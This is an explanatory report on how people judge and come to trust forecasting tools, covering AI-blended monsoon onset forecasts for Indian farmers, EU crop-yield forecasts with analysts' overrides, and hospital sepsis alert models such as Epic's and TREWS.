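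The calculation starts with past onset dates. Suppose that in ten past years the monsoon reached a village in the first week of June once, the second week three times, the third week three times, the fourth week twice and the fifth week once. Before the season, the chance of onset in the fourth week is 2 in 10, or 20%. Now suppose three weeks pass without onset. The seven years in which the rains had started by then no longer apply. Of the three remaining years, two had onset in the fourth week, so the chance is now 2 in 3, or 67%.

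A forecast can be more accurate than one baseline and less accurate than another. Suppose a company always gives a 50% chance in this situation without looking at any weather data. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is 67%, the average score is 0.44 for the historical average of 20%, 0.25 for the company and 0.22 for the farmer who counted the dry weeks. The company could truthfully advertise an error 43% smaller than that of the historical average, but the farmer would still do worse by relying on the company's forecast than on the count of dry weeks.

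Aitken and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a smooth curve fitted to more than a century of rain-gauge records. In one area near 18°N, if the monsoon has not started by 26 June, the chance of onset in the following week is 9% according to the fixed record and 42% according to the evolving baseline.

This baseline assumes that farmers know the local history and update correctly, so real farmers are probably less accurate. The farmers in Telangana disagreed by weeks. A forecast that beats the baseline should help most farmers, though some may have information that the baseline leaves out, such as news of how far the monsoon has advanced.

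The baseline matters most for farmers who take a forecast at face value, because they gain only if it is better than what they already believed. A farmer who combines the forecast with her own knowledge can gain from any new information in it, even if it is less accurate than her own view. Aitken and colleagues build the evolving expectations into the forecast itself, so that farmers don't have to do the combining. But a farmer who still adjusts the forecast herself, moving the date later because of dry weeks it has already allowed for, counts the same evidence twice.

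### The forecasts of 2025

In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare texted forecasts made this way to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The program built on a 2024 pilot in five states, in which 8.6 million farmers received forecasts of the season's total rainfall, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*.

A team led from the University of Chicago chose the models by testing seven of them on nearly 60 monsoon seasons since 1965 (University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*). The best were the European centre's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with machine learning. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested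 models on the agricultural onset of the monsoon, an event that matters to farmers. Aitken and colleagues define this as the first five-day wet spell that brings a normal amount of rain for the place and is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within the next 30 days.

That definition is hard to use with a weather model, because forecasting onset two weeks ahead would require predicting rainfall 45 days ahead, which current AI models can't do with any skill. The team therefore combined AIFS and NeuralGCM with the evolving expectations in a statistical formula whose weights depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. The formula treats a predicted wet spell as a likely onset if it falls when the monsoon often starts, but gives it less weight if it falls too early in the season, because early rain is often a false start.

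On their own, the AI models did not reliably beat the evolving expectations more than a week ahead, and NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than that of the evolving expectations and 25% better than that of the fixed record. Its advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted out to four weeks, compared with three weeks in tests on 1965 to 1978.

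The 2025 monsoon was unusual. It reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, which led many people to expect early rain farther north. By 29 May it had stopped advancing, and it did not move again for about 20 days. The blended forecasts predicted this pause. They scored about 20% better than the fixed record that season, partly because the fixed record did so badly in such an unusual year. The blend was about as accurate as in a typical season. It also beat the evolving expectations, which is a fairer comparison.

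Those scores leave out some of the forecasts that farmers received. The team made forecasts for map squares about 200 km across. In seven of them, the agricultural onset came before the first message, and in five more, one message went out one to three days after onset. The ministry kept sending forecasts until the IMD declared that the monsoon had arrived, which the IMD defines differently from agricultural onset. The team reasonably excluded the late forecasts because they didn't test the model. But a farmer who reads that the rains are still to come when his field is already wet may well count that as an error, and the coffee growers used their service less after errors they could see.

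The messages gave probabilities so that farmers could apply their own thresholds, as in the cost-loss rule. A message telling everyone to wait would suit only some of them. PxD (2025) led the design of the messages and tested several rounds of wording with farmers. In focus groups, farmers did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, so the team changed its forecasts to count an onset only after the monsoon had reached Kerala.

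### What farmers did with the messages

The organizers' best-known evidence is the account of one farmer, Parasnath Tiwari from the state of Madhya Pradesh, who said that the forecast led him to prepare earlier and switch to more profitable crops, and that "I have increased trust in the forecast". His account shows how a farmer might use such a message, but the organizers chose to publish it, and it can't show how many others did the same. Michael Kremer, an economist who co-directs the Chicago forecasting initiative and co-founded PxD, put the likely return at more than $100 for farmers per dollar of government spending. His figure is an organizer's projection, not a result measured in 2025.

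An experiment in the eastern state of Odisha could provide better evidence. The state government could not phone every farmer, so it randomly chose 57 administrative blocks where farmers would get the forecasts by recorded voice call as well as by text. Farmers in about 60 other blocks got only the texts. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a telephone survey of 2,058 farmers in the two groups about whether they remembered and understood the forecasts and whether they changed what or when they planted. Harigaya's *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (2025) lists similar outcomes. Neither gives results, so there is still no public measurement of how the 2025 forecasts affected trust or decisions.

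When the results appear, they will show only what the calls added, because both groups got the texts. If both groups planted the same way, the texts might have had no effect or might have been enough by themselves. PxD also ran larger surveys in three states without a comparison group. In Odisha it deliberately included more of the farmers who had answered and listened to calls the year before, so the raw percentages will exaggerate how many paid attention.

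The emphasis on decisions follows an argument by Aitken and colleagues that profits from a single season are a poor test of a forecast. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood and farmers pay for precautions, but no flood comes, even a perfect experiment that year would show that the forecast cost them money. Changed decisions are easier to measure, and a farmer who changes her plans because of an accurate forecast must expect to gain from it. But this argument assumes that she understood the forecast, since a farmer who mistakes a 30% chance of monsoon onset for a promise of rain will also change her plans.

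### The 2026 monsoon

In May 2026 the IMD introduced its own AI-based onset forecasts for 16 states and more than 3,000 sub-districts (Sharma, 2026, *Now, get AI-enabled weather forecast from IMD*). The forecasts come out every Wednesday and cover up to four weeks ahead, with an error margin of around four days, according to a minister quoted by Outlook Business.

The new system started in a year when forecasters expected low rainfall. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, often weakens the Indian monsoon, and in June the APEC Climate Center gave a 99.4% probability of strong El Niño conditions from July to December (Business Today, *Monsoon 2026*, 2026). The IMD expected only 90% of normal rainfall and gave a 60% chance of a deficient season (Sangomla, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*, 2026).

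The agency's traditional forecast, issued on 15 May, predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, five days earlier than usual, according to *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). *Monsoon* (2026), a Deccan Chronicle editorial, put the arrival about five days beyond the forecast's four-day margin of error, or about nine days after the predicted date. The rains then stalled. *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that by mid-June rainfall was 38% below normal nationally and 62% below normal in central India, and that a longer lull threatened to delay sowing.

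The missed date was for Kerala, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the new local forecasts are. Farmers may not separate the two, since both come from the same agency. No one seems to have published an assessment yet of how the local forecasts performed during the stall. The four-day margin can't replace one, because its significance depends on how far ahead the forecasts were made. A four-day error would be impressive in a forecast made four weeks ahead, but not in one made the week before the rains.

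### Common standards for forecasts

A farmer can't be expected to ask how an agency calculated its margin of error, and many officials who buy forecasts would not know to ask either. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom". AI models have made forecasts cheap enough for start-ups, academic groups and app developers to offer. If buyers can't tell good forecasts from bad ones, a producer who saves money on quality can undercut one who doesn't. Farmers who lose a crop to a bad forecast may then distrust better ones later.

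Under the proposal, researchers, companies, weather agencies and others would agree on how to evaluate farm forecasts, and people would certify that a forecast producer has followed the rules. The proposal has four principles.

| Principle | Example of a requirement | Example of a mistake it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Describe the tests well enough for others to repeat them | A buyer prefers a 30% gain over a weak baseline to a 5% gain over a strong one |
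| Relevant evaluation | Compare the forecast with past averages and with leading free models | An official pays for a forecast that is worse than a free one |
| Skill on new data | State which data trained the model and which tested it | Developers adjust the model to suit the test years, so the test flatters it |
| Relevance to decisions | Test whether users understand the message | Farmers take a 90% chance of rain to mean heavy rain |

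Some problems are hard for even a careful buyer to spot. In one invented example, a respected global model scores well on rainfall overall but often predicts a little rain on days that turn out dry. It forecasts more than twice as many wet days as occur, so a farmer waiting for a dry day to harvest would see few in the forecast. In another, a flood model correctly predicted the last three large floods, but its developers did not mention that it had predicted ten in all. To catch such omissions, the standards would require producers to score every forecast on a regular schedule, including those for weeks when nothing happened.

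Several people who built the 2025 forecasts also wrote the proposal, so they would be helping to set the rules for their own product and its competitors. Their programme meets many of the proposal's requirements. The team published its forecasts as it made them, checked their calibration and used a demanding baseline. Its tests on past seasons are weaker evidence, because it had used the same years to choose the models. The 2025 forecasts avoid that problem but cover only one season.

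Certification would let farmers rely on people who can check a model, much as the farmers in Telangana relied on ICRISAT's name. It would probably justify giving a new forecast more weight in its first year than those farmers did. It would be less useful for judging whether a forecast message works, which is the part of the proposal that Aitken and colleagues develop least. A team can test a model on 60 past monsoons before sending any texts, but to learn how farmers interpret a 30% chance, it has to ask them.

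## Crop-yield forecasts and the analysts who adjust them

Nobody can directly observe a country's wheat yield, so it is known only from statistics that national authorities compile after the harvest. Governments and traders can't wait that long, so they use forecasts made while the crop is still growing. These estimate the yield in tonnes per hectare for a whole country, or for a province or district. Multiplying the yield by the area sown gives the expected production.

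The European Commission gets its forecasts from MARS (Monitoring Agricultural Resources), a system at its Joint Research Centre. Analysts there have published national forecasts since 1993, in a monthly bulletin during the growing season. Zachow, Aleksovska and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the added value of subseasonal weather forecasts* that the Commission's agriculture department uses them to estimate supply and guide export licensing. The forecasts also go to a market information system that the G20 countries set up after the 2007–2008 food crisis. Van der Velde, Biavetti and colleagues (2018) report that the main business users are market information, finance and consultancy firms, followed by commodity traders, and that downloads peak in the month before harvest.

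### How an analyst arrives at a figure

*In-season performance of European Union wheat forecasts during extreme impacts* (van der Velde, Baruth and colleagues, 2018) describes how analysts forecast wheat yields. Early in the year, they do little more than extend past yields. From May, when much of Europe's wheat is flowering, they take the season's growing conditions into account.

A crop model simulates how wheat grows in each area, using measurements from more than 4,000 weather stations and a ten-day weather forecast. Satellite images show how green the fields are. The analyst responsible for a country chooses a trend to represent slow changes such as better seed, then a statistical method to estimate how far this year's yield will differ from that trend. One method, regression, links past yields to indicators such as simulated growth. Another, similarity analysis, averages the yields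 of the past years most like the current one, giving the closest matches the most weight.

Different choices give different forecasts. The analyst sets aside forecasts that are not statistically significant or make no causal sense, and consults colleagues who specialize in weather, satellite data and crop models. News reports may also influence which forecast she chooses. Two or three days before publication, the analysts present their reasoning to each other, and supervisors check the figures. If no method produces a yield the analyst finds believable, she can enter her own, which the centre calls a custom value.

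Van der Velde and colleagues checked the wheat forecasts for the years of each country's lowest, median and highest yields between 1993 and 2013. By July, forecasts for the median years were within about 2% of the reported yield. Forecasts were about 10% too high in the worst years and about 8% too low in the best.

Some of this apparently excessive caution is unavoidable, because the researchers picked the years by their outcomes, and even an ideal forecast will usually be less extreme than the most extreme outcome in two decades. A fairer test would be to pick the years in which analysts predicted a very low yield and check whether the reported yield was even lower.

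The errors also depended on the cause of the loss. In dry countries such as Spain, analysts anticipated drought losses about two months ahead, because the crop model represents water shortage well. Heavy rain late in the season, which can flatten wheat just before harvest, was harder to anticipate. So a trader has reason to trust a drought warning for Spain more than a forecast of a good harvest in the Netherlands made during a wet June.

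### Machine learning compared with MARS

MARS did not use machine learning when Paudel, Boogaard and colleagues (2021) built a general machine learning method for forecasting crop yields. *Machine learning for regional crop yield forecasting in Europe* (Paudel, Boogaard and colleagues, 2022) compared an improved version of the method with past MARS forecasts in 35 cases, each a crop in one country. The models predicted regional yields, which the researchers combined into national figures. The table shows errors as a percentage of the average yield, and the machine learning errors are those of the improved version.

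| Time of forecast | Cases where machine learning had the smaller error | Median error, MARS | Median error, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days before harvest | 25 of 35 | not given | not given |
| 60 days before harvest | 22 of 35 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| End of season | 13 of 35 | 6.7% | 7.5% |

The counts slightly overstate machine learning's performance, because the researchers counted a win if either the old or the improved version beat MARS. Their abstract reports 18 wins at 60 days, apparently for the improved version alone. The difference between machine learning and MARS at 60 days could easily have been due to chance, but MARS was significantly better at the end of the season.

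Machine learning did best when the analysts had the least information. For wheat, 120 days before harvest is usually March or early April, when MARS forecasts are still mostly extensions of past trends. By harvest, the analysts have read farming magazines and news reports that were not in the models' data. Results varied widely by crop and country. For soft wheat in Spain, the error was 4% for machine learning and 10% for MARS, while for sunflowers in Bulgaria it was 16% for machine learning and 5% for MARS.

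A national forecast can be accurate even when many of the regional forecasts behind it are not. In several years, the forecasts for many Spanish wheat regions were off by more than 25%, but the errors largely cancelled out in the national figure. The regional forecasts were also less accurate in bad years. When the researchers sorted yields into five classes from very low to very high, the models put 71% of regions in the right class for potatoes in 2013, an average harvest, but only 53% for soft wheat in 2016, when the harvest failed in northern France.

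Although some comparisons show machine learning doing worse in bad years, *Yield forecasting with machine learning and small data* (2021) found that its models mostly lost less accuracy in the poorest years than a simple benchmark based on the crop's peak greenness.

More recent models still have trouble distinguishing good years from bad. *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested statistical, crop and machine learning models on maize in 36 countries and wheat in 27. The best machine learning model beat the best traditional one in 72% of countries for maize and 78% for wheat, with median error reductions of 8.8% and 11.9%. The traditional models were a historical average, a trend and a crop model, so the result does not show how machine learning would compare with MARS and its analysts. The researchers also used test scores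 to identify the best model for each country, whereas an analyst has to choose one before the season.

Much of the models' accuracy came from consistent differences in yield between regions. For the best models, the typical correlation between predicted and actual yields across regions was 0.73 for maize and 0.84 for wheat, where 1 would be a perfect match. For departures from a region's own average, the best correlations were only 0.16 for maize and 0.18 for wheat, and the wheat figure came from the traditional crop model. An analyst who trusted a model for its overall accuracy could therefore be relying on it to warn of a bad year, which is the task it does worst.

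Zachow and colleagues tried using machine learning to correct the analysts' forecasts. They first checked MARS's May wheat forecasts for 24 countries from 2007 to 2024. The forecasts were more accurate than simply predicting the average yield for the period in only 10 countries, which did not include France or Germany. This benchmark is slightly harsh, because the average includes harvests that had not yet happened when the forecasts were made. The researchers then trained a model to predict MARS's errors from the MARS forecast itself, recent dryness and a four-week weather forecast.

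The correction reduced the average error in 10 countries according to the paper's results, or 8 according to its abstract. In Spain, the error fell from 0.39 to 0.30 tonnes per hectare. But even when the researchers gave the model the weather that actually followed, it missed the collapse of French wheat in 2016 and the heavy German losses of 2018, because its training data covered only 17 other years and included nothing like either season.

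In 2026 the Joint Research Centre's *Crop monitoring and yield forecasting in the EU and neighbourhood* listed "testing and implementation" of AI under current research. It did not specify how much AI contributed to the published figures.

### How little ten seasons can show

Hurricane forecasters can score a forecast within days, but a yield analyst gets one result per crop and country each year, and even that arrives in stages. Germany's statistical office publishes preliminary yields in early August and late September, before the final figures, according to *Choosing multiple linear regressions for weather-based crop yield prediction with ABSOLUT v1.2*.

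Suppose an analyst is comparing two wheat models for one country. Model A has a typical error of 6% and model B 8%, but she doesn't know this and thinks each is equally likely to be better. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, A will be closer to the reported yield in about 59% of seasons. Each season in which A is closer therefore multiplies the odds that it is the better model by 59/41, or about 1.44, and each season in which B is closer divides them by the same amount.

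| Seasons won by A, out of ten | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 7 | 81% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 9 | 95% |

A has only about a 4% chance of winning nine or more seasons. The analyst would learn more by comparing the sizes of the errors, but B, the worse model, still has a 19% chance of having the smaller typical error (the root mean square) over ten seasons and about a 6% chance over 30.

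Ten seasons provide even less information about failed harvests. If a harvest fails once in ten years on average, there is a 35% chance that the analyst will see no failures in those ten seasons. Looking at more countries provides only limited extra evidence, because the same weather can affect several of them, as when drought and heat cut wheat production in France, Germany and Italy in 2003. Older seasons are also an imperfect guide, since yields in France and Germany have varied much more since 2000.

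An analyst who keeps using a familiar system after a new model beats it in six seasons out of ten is therefore not necessarily showing algorithm aversion. She may not need to choose between them, because she can average their forecasts. If the errors of A and B are independent, the average has a typical error of 5%, lower than either model's alone. If their errors are correlated, the average beats A only when the correlation is below about 0.46. Checking that correlation for MARS and a machine learning model could be more useful than trying to decide which is better.

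### Asking experts whether a model makes sense

Analysts can also judge a model by how it reaches its forecasts, without waiting for more harvests. In *Interpretability of deep learning models for crop yield forecasting*, Paudel, de Wit and colleagues (2023) tested this with a neural network for soft wheat and maize in France. Before running it, they asked five experts to score how each factor, such as temperature or soil moisture, should affect yield at each stage of growth, from −1 for a strong negative effect to 1 for a strong positive one.

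The researchers then estimated how much each factor contributed to the network's forecasts. Four of the five experts rated whether the direction and relative size of these contributions made sense, and discussed the results. The five included two MARS analysts and two of the paper's co-authors.

The experts generally accepted the contributions of long-term trends and, for wheat, of plant growth. They found the maize results harder to accept, because wetter soil appeared to lower the yield. The network also failed to capture the harm from extreme heat. The experts expected very high temperatures around flowering to reduce yields, but such heat raised the network's wheat forecasts.

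Some results that had surprised the experts seemed reasonable after discussion. For example, irrigation appeared to lower wheat yields, which the experts attributed to irrigated land being concentrated in the south of France, where yields are low anyway. They had also expected wet conditions to help wheat all season, but accepted the network's finding that wet conditions early in the season hurt it.

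These may be real insights, but experts can often find a plausible reason for a wrong result too. The study included no deliberately false explanations, so it can't show whether the experts would have rejected one. It also didn't test whether seeing the explanations changed how much anyone would rely on a forecast.

The review was most useful where it found a fault. An analyst who knows that the network predicts higher wheat yields when it is hot at flowering has a specific reason to overrule its forecast in a heatwave, even if it is accurate on average. Without the review, she might need many seasons to discover the fault. The European Commission also uses charts of each factor's importance to help people interpret yield forecasts from its early warning system for food security. Those users may know less agronomy than the four reviewers, so they may be less able to spot such a fault.

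### Whether overrides help

Van der Velde and colleagues provide the best evidence on MARS analysts' overrides, because the centre has recorded the method behind each forecast since 2006. They examined 36 cases in which a country had an extremely low or high wheat yield. Only nine forecasts came within 5% of the reported yield, of which six came from similarity analysis and three were custom values.

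In Romania in 2011, an analyst entered a forecast of 3.46 tonnes per hectare, and the reported yield was a record 3.62. In Luxembourg the same year, an analyst entered 5.82, the lowest forecast ever made for the country, but the yield was even lower, at 5.54. In other cases, such as Ireland in 2012, the analyst kept to the standard methods and the forecast was poor.

Three good custom values aren't enough to show that overriding helps. Three would be impressive out of four attempts but poor out of twenty, and each needs to be compared with the statistical forecast it replaced. A study of extreme years also leaves out false alarms, where an analyst enters a disastrous yield and the harvest turns out normal. To measure the value of overrides, the centre could save the best statistical forecast beside every custom value and score both, in ordinary years as well as extreme ones.

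### Whether readers act on the forecasts

Even less is known about how readers use the bulletin. *JRC MARS Bulletin Survey 2018* (Biavetti, Bassu and colleagues, 2022) covers 149 readers, of whom 34% worked in trade and 17% in farming or farmers' organisations. Almost three quarters rated the bulletin useful or very useful, and more than 80% said the same of its yield forecasts. But the questionnaire had no question about whether readers had ever changed a purchase, a sale or a planting plan because of a forecast.

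The survey is also a weak measure of trust. Biavetti and colleagues treat it as indicative only, because only 149 people answered when the bulletin had 1,500 to 2,500 downloads. Anyone who had stopped reading the bulletin after a bad forecast was unlikely to see the survey. The researchers also did not target the officials who receive the bulletin by direct email, including those in the agriculture department, its main user.

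Farmers may know the forecasts only from news reports, such as Agriland's *Steady-as-she-goes yield outlook maintained for EU winter crops*, and they may have reasons other than accuracy to doubt official figures. *Challenges and opportunities in remote sensing-based crop monitoring* describes concerns that the governments and organisations behind crop-monitoring systems could withhold unfavourable information, and notes that outsiders can hardly challenge a forecast without its code and data. These concerns are an argument for openness, but they do not show how many farmers or traders distrust the figures.

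Market prices could be better evidence of reliance. Van der Velde and colleagues note that researchers have studied how commodity markets react when crop forecasts come out. If traders lose trust after a large revision, prices should move less in response to the next forecast, after allowing for how much new information it contains. MARS publishes on a fixed monthly schedule, so researchers could look for this weaker response without questioning traders.

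## Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Doctors and nurses who receive a sepsis warning often can't tell from the patient's outcome whether the warning was correct, even though they see that outcome within hours or days. Crop analysts have to wait until after the harvest, but they then learn whether a forecast was right.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) attribute 1.7 million American hospital stays a year to sepsis and cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Treatment usually starts with antibiotics and fluids, which hospitals can give quickly. Recognizing who needs them is harder, because a fever, a fast pulse or confusion can have many other causes. Doctors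 can't simply treat everyone who might have sepsis, because unnecessary antibiotics can harm patients and breed resistant bacteria.

Many hospitals run software that searches electronic patient records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. Staff have responded very differently to three such systems in the United States: the Epic Sepsis Model, TREWS and Sepsis Watch.

### Why a correct warning can look false

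Sepsis warnings are harder to check against outcomes than weather forecasts, because they are meant to help staff prevent what they predict. When treatment works, the warnings look less accurate than they were. Suppose a system warns about 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If early antibiotics prevent it in 8 of them, the records will show only 12 cases, and the system will appear to have been right 12% of the time instead of 20%.

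A doctor's response to a false sepsis warning can make the warning look correct. Under a common research definition called Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the patient's organs start to fail at about the same time. Records don't show what doctors suspect, so researchers infer it from orders for antibiotics and for laboratory cultures of blood or other fluids. If a warning leads a doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, that patient may count as a case of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured for a system already in use.

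Experts also disagree about what counts as sepsis. Of the 198,494 hospital visits that Dutta and colleagues examined, 5,832 met the Sepsis-3 definition, but only 2,366 met the one based on the federal quality measure for hospitals. In at least 3,466 visits, a warning would have been right under Sepsis-3 but wrong under the other definition. A nurse therefore has much less evidence from her own cases about how far to trust a system than the coffee growers had.

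### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a statistical formula that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers in Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model covering 38,455 stays at their university's hospital. The table shows how often the model gave an alert before sepsis, at a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

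| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| **No sepsis** | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| **Total** | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model gave alerts for 33% of the patients with sepsis (843 of 2,552) and 17% of those without it. There were 14 times as many patients without sepsis, so false alarms outnumbered correct alerts by about seven to one, and only 12% of alerts were correct. A patient's chance of having sepsis was about 7% before an alert, so an alert did not quite double it.

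By the cost-loss rule, one correct alert in eight could still be good enough, because checking eight patients takes little effort compared with the harm of missing one case of sepsis. But doctors were already treating most of the correctly flagged patients promptly. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

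Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that doctors and ward nurses should use a higher one. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

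Those 183 patients matter, and hospitals can choose their own threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed even more. No threshold can make up for poor ranking. Given a random patient who developed sepsis and a random patient who did not, the model gave the first a higher score only 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

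Much of that gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

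A later study found a more serious problem with the model, which did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Mirugwe's *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

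Doctors can easily trust a model like this more than they should. Its alerts tend to match what the doctor already suspects and often turn out to be right, so a doctor who counts the correct alerts will think well of the model even though it adds little to what she knows. A low score is more dangerous, because if she hasn't thought of sepsis and has ordered no tests, the score may be low partly for that reason, and she would be wrong to treat it as a second opinion.

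The model's accuracy also depended on where and when hospitals used it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two Texas emergency departments, only 7.6% of alerts were right, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, where warnings would be most useful.

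When COVID-19 arrived, alerts per day rose by 43% within weeks, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The Michigan hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020. Its nurses had learned what an alert meant under ordinary conditions, so their experience was unreliable for interpreting alerts during the pandemic.

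### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible machine learning method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, where it was already sending alerts to staff. It ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

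The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. Its ranking was only slightly worse when Wong and colleagues used scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used to check for sepsis). It typically flagged patients 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders. But staff could see the alerts, and some doctors may have placed the orders because of them, which would make the model look as though it had predicted those orders. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model without showing staff its alerts at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its ranking accuracy fell from 89% to 75% when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

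The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if no blood count is available. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases gives advance warning of only about 42% of all cases. A doctor who has heard that the model catches 60% of cases could therefore trust the absence of an alert too much, particularly when a patient has just arrived.

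Per-patient figures may also greatly understate how many false alarms staff see. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran a version without local retraining silently in three hospitals near Boston. Of the patients it flagged, 14.5% developed sepsis, which is about six false alarms for each correct one. But the model scores patients repeatedly during their stay, and a high score at 9 am is of little use if sepsis develops four days later. Only 4% of alerts were followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is 24 false alarms for each correct one. Wong and colleagues, using a 12-hour window, found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

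Hospitals can try to preserve staff's trust by muting further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first, but this may make the system less reliable. Wong and colleagues recommend this kind of muting, and found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same pause cut the model's ranking accuracy from 62% to 53%, close to guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and muting can then suppress a later, correctly timed alert.

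By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the old one. Doctors who move between hospitals may encounter both versions under the same name.

### Why staff dismiss alerts

Frequent warnings can lead people to stop paying attention to them, a problem doctors call alert fatigue. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization*, a 2022 survey of trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital, 62.5% of those who knew about the hospital's sepsis alert named alert fatigue as a major concern. Only about one in seven of the trainees invited replied, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to answer.

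*End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, based on interviews with users of Epic's system, found that clinicians dismissed alerts when they contradicted the clinicians' own assessment, interrupted urgent work or concerned a patient whom someone was already evaluating for sepsis. Weissman (2022) interviewed 15 clinicians in Philadelphia for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*. They also disliked alerts that didn't suggest a next step. One had often clicked "no suspected sepsis" on an existing alert "just to get it off the screen".

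The number of dismissed alerts is a poor measure of distrust. Mirugwe cites a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as much as to the model. Closing an alert does the patient no harm if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics, but a doctor who closes alerts without reading them may miss the one patient in 38 whose treatment is late.

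The way an alert arrives also strongly affects whether staff respond to it. In a small study in an intensive care unit, *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*, staff acknowledged 3% of sepsis alerts that appeared in the electronic record, compared with 51% of simulated alerts sent as text pages. They typically responded to a page in two minutes. The novelty of the pages may have helped, and nobody knows how long staff would have kept answering if most had been false alarms.

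### TREWS and its users' judgments

Staff responded much more often to TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with a company called Bayesian Health. Over two years it screened 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals and gave alerts for 31,591 of them. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of all alerts, and within three hours for 73% of all alerts. Earlier systems typically got responses to between 6% and 45% of alerts, or needed dedicated staff to handle them.

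Staff had better reason to respond to TREWS alerts. The system flagged 82% of the 9,805 patients whom researchers later classified as having had sepsis, and about one in four of its alerts was correct. Clinicians who opened an alert could also record whether they believed the patient had sepsis, though they didn't have to.

Clinicians recorded their judgments, so these can be compared with the later classification. The table gives approximate figures for the 28,243 alerts they evaluated.

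| | Later classified as sepsis | Not classified as sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician confirmed sepsis** | 5,400 | 5,300 |
| **Clinician did not** | 2,200 | 15,400 |

The clinicians were selective, confirming 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and about 25% of the others. About half of the alerts they confirmed were correct, compared with 27% of all those they evaluated, but they also rejected 29% of the correct alerts.

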